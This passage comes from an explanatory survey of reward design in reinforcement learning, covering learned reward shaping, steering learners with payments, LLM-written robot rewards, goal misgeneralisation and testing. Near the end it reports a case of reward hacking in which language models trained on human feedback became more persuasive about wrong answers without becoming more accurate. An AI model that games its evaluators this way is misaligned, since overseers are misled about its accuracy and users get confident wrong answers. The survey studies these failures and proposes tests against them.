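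Both EXPRD and EXPADARD need a teacher who has solved the task. If nobody has, the agent can try to build a more helpful reward from its own experience. In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021), the agent ranks its past attempts by the original reward and fits a denser reward that agrees with the ranking. It then trains on the fitted reward and repeats the process with its new attempts. The agent learned faster than with the original reward, and in some tasks about as fast as with a hand-designed dense reward. Under certain conditions, the fitted reward has the same optimal policy as the original.

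Devidze points out that this method can't begin until some attempt earns a reward, because until then all attempts tie. EXPLORS (exploration-guided reward shaping), which Devidze and co-authors published in 2022, therefore adds a bonus for exploration:

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)+R_\phi(s,a)+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{(\lambda/B_{\max})^2+n(s)}}$$

The first term is the original reward. The last term is a bonus that starts at $B_{\max}$ and shrinks as $n(s)$, the number of visits to the state or to a group of similar states, grows. With $\lambda=B_{\max}=1$, the bonus falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 visits.

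The agent learns the middle term, $R_\phi$, with much the same calculation that EXPADARD's teacher uses. It doesn't have the target's action values, so it uses its own estimates. When an action leads to more original reward than the agent usually gets from that state, the agent raises that action's learned reward relative to those of the other actions.

Devidze analyses a simplified version on a chain. The goal is $n_1$ steps to the right of the start, and the agent earns the only reward by moving right once more from the goal. Another $n_2$ states extend to the left of the start, away from the goal. The last column uses $n_1=20$ and $n_2=10$.

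| What the agent adds to the original reward | Steps needed to learn the optimal policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 640 |
| Learned reward | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| Both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 32 |

The learned reward is useless by itself here because the agent has nothing to learn it from. Once the bonus has brought the agent to the goal, the learned reward saves it about twenty repeat trips. The figures apply to a stylised learner, but EXPLORS also sped up learning in experiments on a chain and on versions of ROOM and LINEK, some with distracting rewards.

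An agent that designs its own rewards has weaker guarantees, because the learned reward doesn't have to take the potential form. Devidze's comparison of methods lists self-designed rewards as informative but not invariant. It doesn't rate how easy they are to read, because they aren't meant to be read.

Letting training change the measure used to evaluate the agent is also risky. Wu and colleagues' preference cost, for example, depends on predicted outcomes. If training adjusts the predictor to match the preferences instead of the facts, the measured cost falls while the actual outcomes stay the same. EXPLORS limits this risk by evaluating its learned reward against the original reward, which the agent can't change.

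A designer who knows a good policy and has to explain the reward should therefore write the reward themselves. Letting the agent shape its own reward makes more sense when nobody knows a good policy and the designer can check the result against a trustworthy original reward.

### Steering learners with rewards of their own

Recent work on steering studies learning agents that already have preferences, as in the previous sections on payments. The designer adds payments while the agents adapt to them and to each other.

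*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two players each choose to hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. A player who hunts alone gets 0 while the other gets 4. Suppose each hunts 30% of the time. Hunting is then worth 1.5 on average and gathering 2.6, so both players learn to gather. A payment of more than 1.1 for hunting reverses this. Once each player hunts more than two thirds of the time, hunting is the better choice without payment, and the designer can stop paying.

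The keeper can't stop paying in the same way, because a walker who has learned to take the path still prefers the lawn when the bonus ends. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same distinction for very large populations. If the wanted behaviour isn't an equilibrium under the agents' own rewards, the average payment can't fade to zero. The designer has to keep paying enough to offset the agents' own preferences, and only payments beyond that can fade. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), where the designer also influences players through signals, concludes that steering needs constant payments and derives their size from the players' regret.

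Much of this work assumes that agents have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average regret tends to zero. Huang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people, who tend to give recent experience too much weight. In their model the agents' next policy depends only on the current policy and the current reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid\pi_t,\ r+u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the payment. The designer doesn't know the learning rule $f$, but has a list of candidates that includes the true one and can simulate each of them. There is only one attempt with the real agents, since nobody can reset what they have learned.

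The designer therefore plans a strategy in advance that responds to everything the agents have done so far. The designer chooses the strategy that maximises the weighted quality of the final policy minus the payments, averaged over the candidate rules. If the list of candidates is short, the designer can track how probable each one is and set the payments accordingly. For a long list, Huang and colleagues propose using the first part of the run to find out how the agents learn and the rest to steer them. If some strategy can bring the agents close enough to the goal under every candidate rule, the strategy that maximises this objective will also do so, provided the weight is large enough. The designer still has to see the agents' policies at every step.

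*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that earlier work often made strong assumptions about what the steering party knows. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, drop several of these assumptions. In their setting, the designer doesn't know the players' preferences and sees only the outcome of each round. It learns those preferences from how players respond to payments, computes the equilibrium that best serves its own goals, and then recommends actions and pays players to follow them. The payments can fade over time because the target is an equilibrium.

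Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best equilibrium falls as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, and the average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$. Both rates are slow, and after a hundred million rounds these factors are still 0.01 and 0.1. The guarantee also requires players to treat each context the designer announces as a separate learning problem and to resume where they left off when an old context returns. A program can do that, but people would probably carry over what they had learned from one context to the next.

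## Designing rewards by training and testing in large environments

Nearly every guarantee so far requires a table of states, known transition probabilities or a teacher who has already solved the task. Someone designing a reward for a humanoid robot has none of these, because the robot can take infinitely many positions and nobody can compute its optimal policy. The designer can still propose a reward, train an agent on it, judge the agent's behaviour and revise the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

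### Reward design as a search

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this trial and error into a well-defined search problem. They separate the reward that the agent learns from and the fitness, which is the measure the designer cares about. Fitness does the job of the original reward, but it can be any number computed from what the agent did. For an agent $A$ that has to learn in environments $E$ drawn from some distribution, the best reward is

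$$r^*\in\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{E}\big[F(h_{A,E,r})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards the designer considers, $h_{A,E,r}$ is the full history of the agent learning in $E$ with the reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness.

The agent is part of the formula, so the best reward depends on which agent learns from it. An agent that found the best policy immediately would need no reward other than the fitness itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen reward can make up for a weaker agent's limits.

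Singh and colleagues showed this with a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. While the agent was hungry, thirst therefore lowered its reward by 0.04 per step, although the fitness measure ignores thirst. Rewards that ignored thirst did worse, and so did rewards that gave so much for drinking that the agent seldom ate.

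Later definitions changed what the designer judges. Ma, Liang and colleagues look for the reward $R$ that maximises $F(\mathcal A_M(R))$, where $\mathcal A_M(R)$ is the policy that training in the environment $M$ produces. Only the finished policy counts, so mistakes during training cost nothing. Lee and colleagues replace the fitness with a written instruction $I$:

$$R^*\in\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ S\big(L(E,R),\,I\big)$$

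$L$ is the learning algorithm, and $S$ measures how well the resulting behaviour follows the instruction. An instruction can specify how to do the task as well as what to achieve. In all three versions, the designer only has to recognise good behaviour and doesn't need to know the target policy.

### What a test can establish

The neighbour test for small environments compares the target with a short list of policies, and its result covers every alternative. A training run produces one policy, which the designer watches in a limited number of episodes, so it provides evidence only about that learner, those training conditions and the situations that came up.

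A learner can behave well in a test when the reward is wrong, and badly when it is right. Suppose the park keeper offers the bonus of 3 that makes circling optimal. A learner may walk straight through for a while before it discovers that circling earns more. If the keeper stops training before then, every test walk ends at the far side, and the keeper approves the reward. Conversely, a reward given only at the end of a twenty-step path makes the right policy optimal, but the learner may never reach the end.

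Small samples add to the uncertainty. If an agent behaves well in all five test episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 100 episodes without a failure, the upper limit is about 3%, provided that the agent faces the same kinds of situations once deployed.

### Language models that write the reward

Singh and colleagues could try every reward in their set because each consisted of a few numbers. A robot's reward is usually a program, and there are far too many possible programs to try. Eureka, the system of Ma, Liang and colleagues, uses a language model to propose promising ones:

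1. The model (GPT-4 in their experiments) reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward programs, each made up of named parts such as a reward for closeness and a penalty for speed.
3. The system trains an agent on each program and keeps the program whose agent does best at the task.
4. The model sees how each part of the winning reward changed during training and writes 16 new versions.

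Eureka ran five separate searches per task, each repeating this for five rounds, so it could try up to 400 rewards per task. The 29 simulated tasks covered ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of hands. Eureka's rewards outperformed the human experts' rewards in 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The result is more impressive because the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

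Eureka judges a reward mainly by a success measure, so it can't distinguish pushing a package from throwing it. The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues published in 2026, also uses video of the robot's behavior. GPT-5, which processes both images and text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a part for each. After a policy trains with this reward, GPT-5 reviews recordings of the policy, rates each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

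Lee and colleagues compared four sources of rewards on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 whole-body tasks for a humanoid. Eureka used the same model and amount of computing as the new system. "Follows instruction" is a rating from 0 to 1 that another model, GPT-4.1, gave each policy after watching five videos of it.

| Reward | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
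|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Video made little difference on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it left success about the same but made the behaviour follow the instruction much more closely. In the package task, the humanoid soon learned to deliver the box every time, but leaned on it with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and changed the reward so that moving the box forward counted only while both hands touched it. During the search, the instruction rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

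Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time on two of the tasks. Video analysis gave the largest gain, raising the instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Generating eight candidate rewards per round instead of one increased the success rate from 0.20 to 1.

One weakness of the comparison is that a model chose the rewards by watching videos and a similar model graded the results the same way. Both would miss anything they can't see in a video, such as how hard the robot presses. The system also struggled when one subtask interfered with the next. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

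### Diagnosing a reward that fails

A search can replace a bad reward without anyone finding out what was wrong with it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat the job as debugging instead. They studied small grid worlds in which the agent has to complete steps in order, for instance fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Rewards that a language model wrote in a single attempt tended to fail in one of three ways:

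- Small payments for routine actions added up to more than the task was worth. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.
- The model misunderstood the program, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.
- The bonuses were too small to guide the agent. This was rarer, and harder to distinguish from a training problem.

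The method trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If both are below 0.1, the reward may be too weak. The language model then receives its previous code, the training results and any warning, and tries again, up to three times. The agent then trains for 3,000 episodes on the last version.

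The table shows average success rates over ten training runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | With diagnosis and repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (DoorKey 8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Object behind a locked door (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box (UnlockPickup) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
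| Crossing a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Repair helped a great deal in the first two tasks. In the lava task, the agent did better with no added reward at all.

The diagnosis may explain little of the improvement, because the repair prompts also included a standing list of common mistakes that the single attempt lacked. With that list and the training figures but no specific warnings, the success rate was still 87.6% in DoorKey and 70.7% in KeyCorridor. With the figures alone, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. Wang and colleagues then gave the single attempt the same list and a full description of the program. Across three language models and two tasks, repair changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Designers should therefore include the list of mistakes in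 the first prompt, which takes almost no effort.

False alarms can make a reward worse. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching off the rule that warns about high reward with low success raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The rule failed completely for simulated running robots because their tasks have no success signal, so the program recorded every episode as a failure. The warning appeared each time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

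For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the problem was too little training. With the default reward, its average return rose from 453 after 1,000 episodes to 882 after 1,600. Repair with the original rules reached only 525 in the same total number of episodes.

A designer can check in advance whether a new reward is likely to help by measuring how much results vary with the choice of reward. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds (the numbers that set the chance events in training). The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results in DoorKey but only 7% in Hopper, so writing more rewards of the same kind for Hopper would probably achieve little. These estimates are rough because 25 runs leave wide margins of error.

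### Measuring incentives among cooperating agents

In team tasks, the designer must also decide which agent to reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, use the cooking game Overcooked, with two cooks separated by a counter. One has to pass ingredients across it to the other, who fills the pot. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, but the game's built-in shaping also gives 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. In 150 test episodes, agents trained with this shaping delivered 407 soups. None were valid, and 386 contained only one onion.

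Urgun and Gungor measure such incentives directly. They take a recorded moment from the game and replay it twice, once with the agent acting and once with it waiting. The difference in its reward is

$$d_i=r_i(\text{act})-r_i(\text{wait})$$

The built-in reward gives a difference of +5 for picking up a worthless soup, when the difference should be negative. This measurement resembles the neighbour test but covers only the immediate reward at selected moments, so it can be used in an environment that nobody can solve.

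A language model used these measurements to repair the reward. It first penalised both starting an incomplete soup and picking up a worthless one. The differences then had the right signs, but the cooks delivered nothing. The return rose to 110.7 when the model also had the cooks share the reward for placing ingredients. It rose to 128.7 when the model corrected the remaining incentive to pick up bad soup and gave the supplier credit for finished soups.

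Those figures come from the training seed that Urgun and Gungor used to choose the reward. On five new seeds, the same reward averaged 87.2. The same language-model agent without the measurements produced a reward that averaged 37.3, a method modelled on Eureka reached 65.1, and a hand-written reward 65.6. With only five seeds, the lead over the hand-written reward could be due to chance. Training for twice as long almost closed the gap with the Eureka-style method, at 168.0 against 163.1, so in this kitchen much of the benefit was faster learning.

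The clearest result came from changing how the reward is split. Under the repaired reward, the cook who places an ingredient in the pot gets 4.5 points and the supplier gets 1.5. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook, the team's total reward for each event stayed the same, but the average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4. The supplier no longer gained anything from passing ingredients and mostly stopped. The split matters only when each agent learns from its own reward rather than the team's total.

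### What repeated redesign achieves

Each of these studies used its own tasks and training procedures, which makes the methods hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 of the methods into one framework and compares six, giving nearly all six the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the good ones, did best overall. The other five performed about as well as each other.

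The same study tested 30 variations of the loop, and only four clearly helped: keeping the version of the agent that earned the most designed reward during training, summarising the feedback, selecting rewards by task success, and showing the language model its last four attempts. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the reward's weights rather than its structure.

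More rounds did not bring the reward closer to the one supplied with the task. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between the two rewards on a scale where 0 means they have the same optimal policies and random rewards average 0.65. For most methods, the distance started at about 0.2 and rose slightly over five rounds. This distance had almost no relation to how well the agents did. The loop finds rewards that train agents well, whereas the minimum-change program lets the designer state how far the reward moved and which policy it makes optimal.

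Better scores also didn't always mean better behaviour. Two of the study's authors watched recordings and rated whether the agents completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). In one assistance task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

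### Why the agent may not adopt the target

Even if a reward makes the target policy optimal, a trained network may do something else. Training may end too early, as it did for Hopper. Several policies may also earn the same reward in every training situation, so the reward does not favour the intended one. In new situations, the network's actions depend on how it generalises.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the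 end. The reward was correct throughout, and fetching the coin remained the best policy, but going right had earned just as much reward in training.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a test can hide this. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got the moved coin in 55.50% of test levels, because the coin is often in the way. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got it in 59.13%, which could look like partial success without that comparison.

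The remedy in this case is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. However, the designer has to know which feature to vary.

It is hard to guess which feature a network will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per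 pair.

Brown and Young were mainly interested in agents trained on one goal and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new feature, so swapping the order of the stages could change what the agent ended up pursuing. A teacher who adapts the reward during learning should expect earlier rewards to leave similar traces. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. So far it covers only small mazes and objects described by colour and shape.

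Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the designed reward itself is wrong, so the agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which training language models on people's feedback made them better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60%. If the model learns to make wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve 60% of them, the overall rate rises to 75% with no gain in accuracy, and a designer who looked only at the reward would see progress.

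Training in more varied situations would not fix this, because persuasive wrong answers earn the reward in all of them. The designer has to change the reward, for instance by checking answers against known solutions. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is already correct, so the designer has to change the training situations instead.

### Tests to ask for

A reviewer should first ask how the agent scores under the original reward, or under another measure that wasn't used in training or in choosing the reward. This test reveals when an agent collects designed reward without doing the task, but it misses faults in the original reward. For example, the success measure for the package task counts a throw as a delivery. The itch-scratching robot scored well on its task's own reward but poorly on a separate reward based on patients' preferences, so it helps to have more than one measure.

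The reviewer should also see how the agent behaves in changed environments, where the designer has separated features that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. The results should be compared with those of a simple policy that ignores the goal, because otherwise readers may mistake 59% for evidence that the agent understands the goal. It also matters whether a failing agent got stuck or went confidently to the wrong place, because only the latter suggests a wrong goal. This test covers only the features that the designer thought to change. A CoinRun agent that had learned to look for a tall wall instead of the right-hand side would have behaved in much the same way, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell the two apart.

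Retraining from several seeds shows whether a good result was luck. The repaired rewards in KeyCorridor led to success 86.7% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 28.5 points between runs, so some agents did far worse than average. The seeds must be new, since the result for the Overcooked reward fell from 128.7 on the seed used to select it to 87.2 on others. After three successful runs, the chance that a fourth fails could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Retraining can't reveal a fault that all the runs share, as with Langosco and colleagues' agents, which went for the wrong goal consistently across seeds. The same reward can also work differently with another learning algorithm or other training settings, so the reviewer should ask for a run with the settings that the designer will use.

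Finally, somebody should search for unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward. One way is to take each part of the reward, think of how an agent could collect it without doing the task, and write that behaviour as a short program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. Programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place earned about as much as the best trained agents, which shows that the tasks' rewards were at fault and not just the training. In the park, a program that steps onto the path and back again would earn 15.8 with the bonus of 3, compared with 12 for the keeper's target, so the keeper would know about the circling before any walker discovered it. The search can find only shortcuts that the people or programs doing it can come up with, and a more capable agent may find others.
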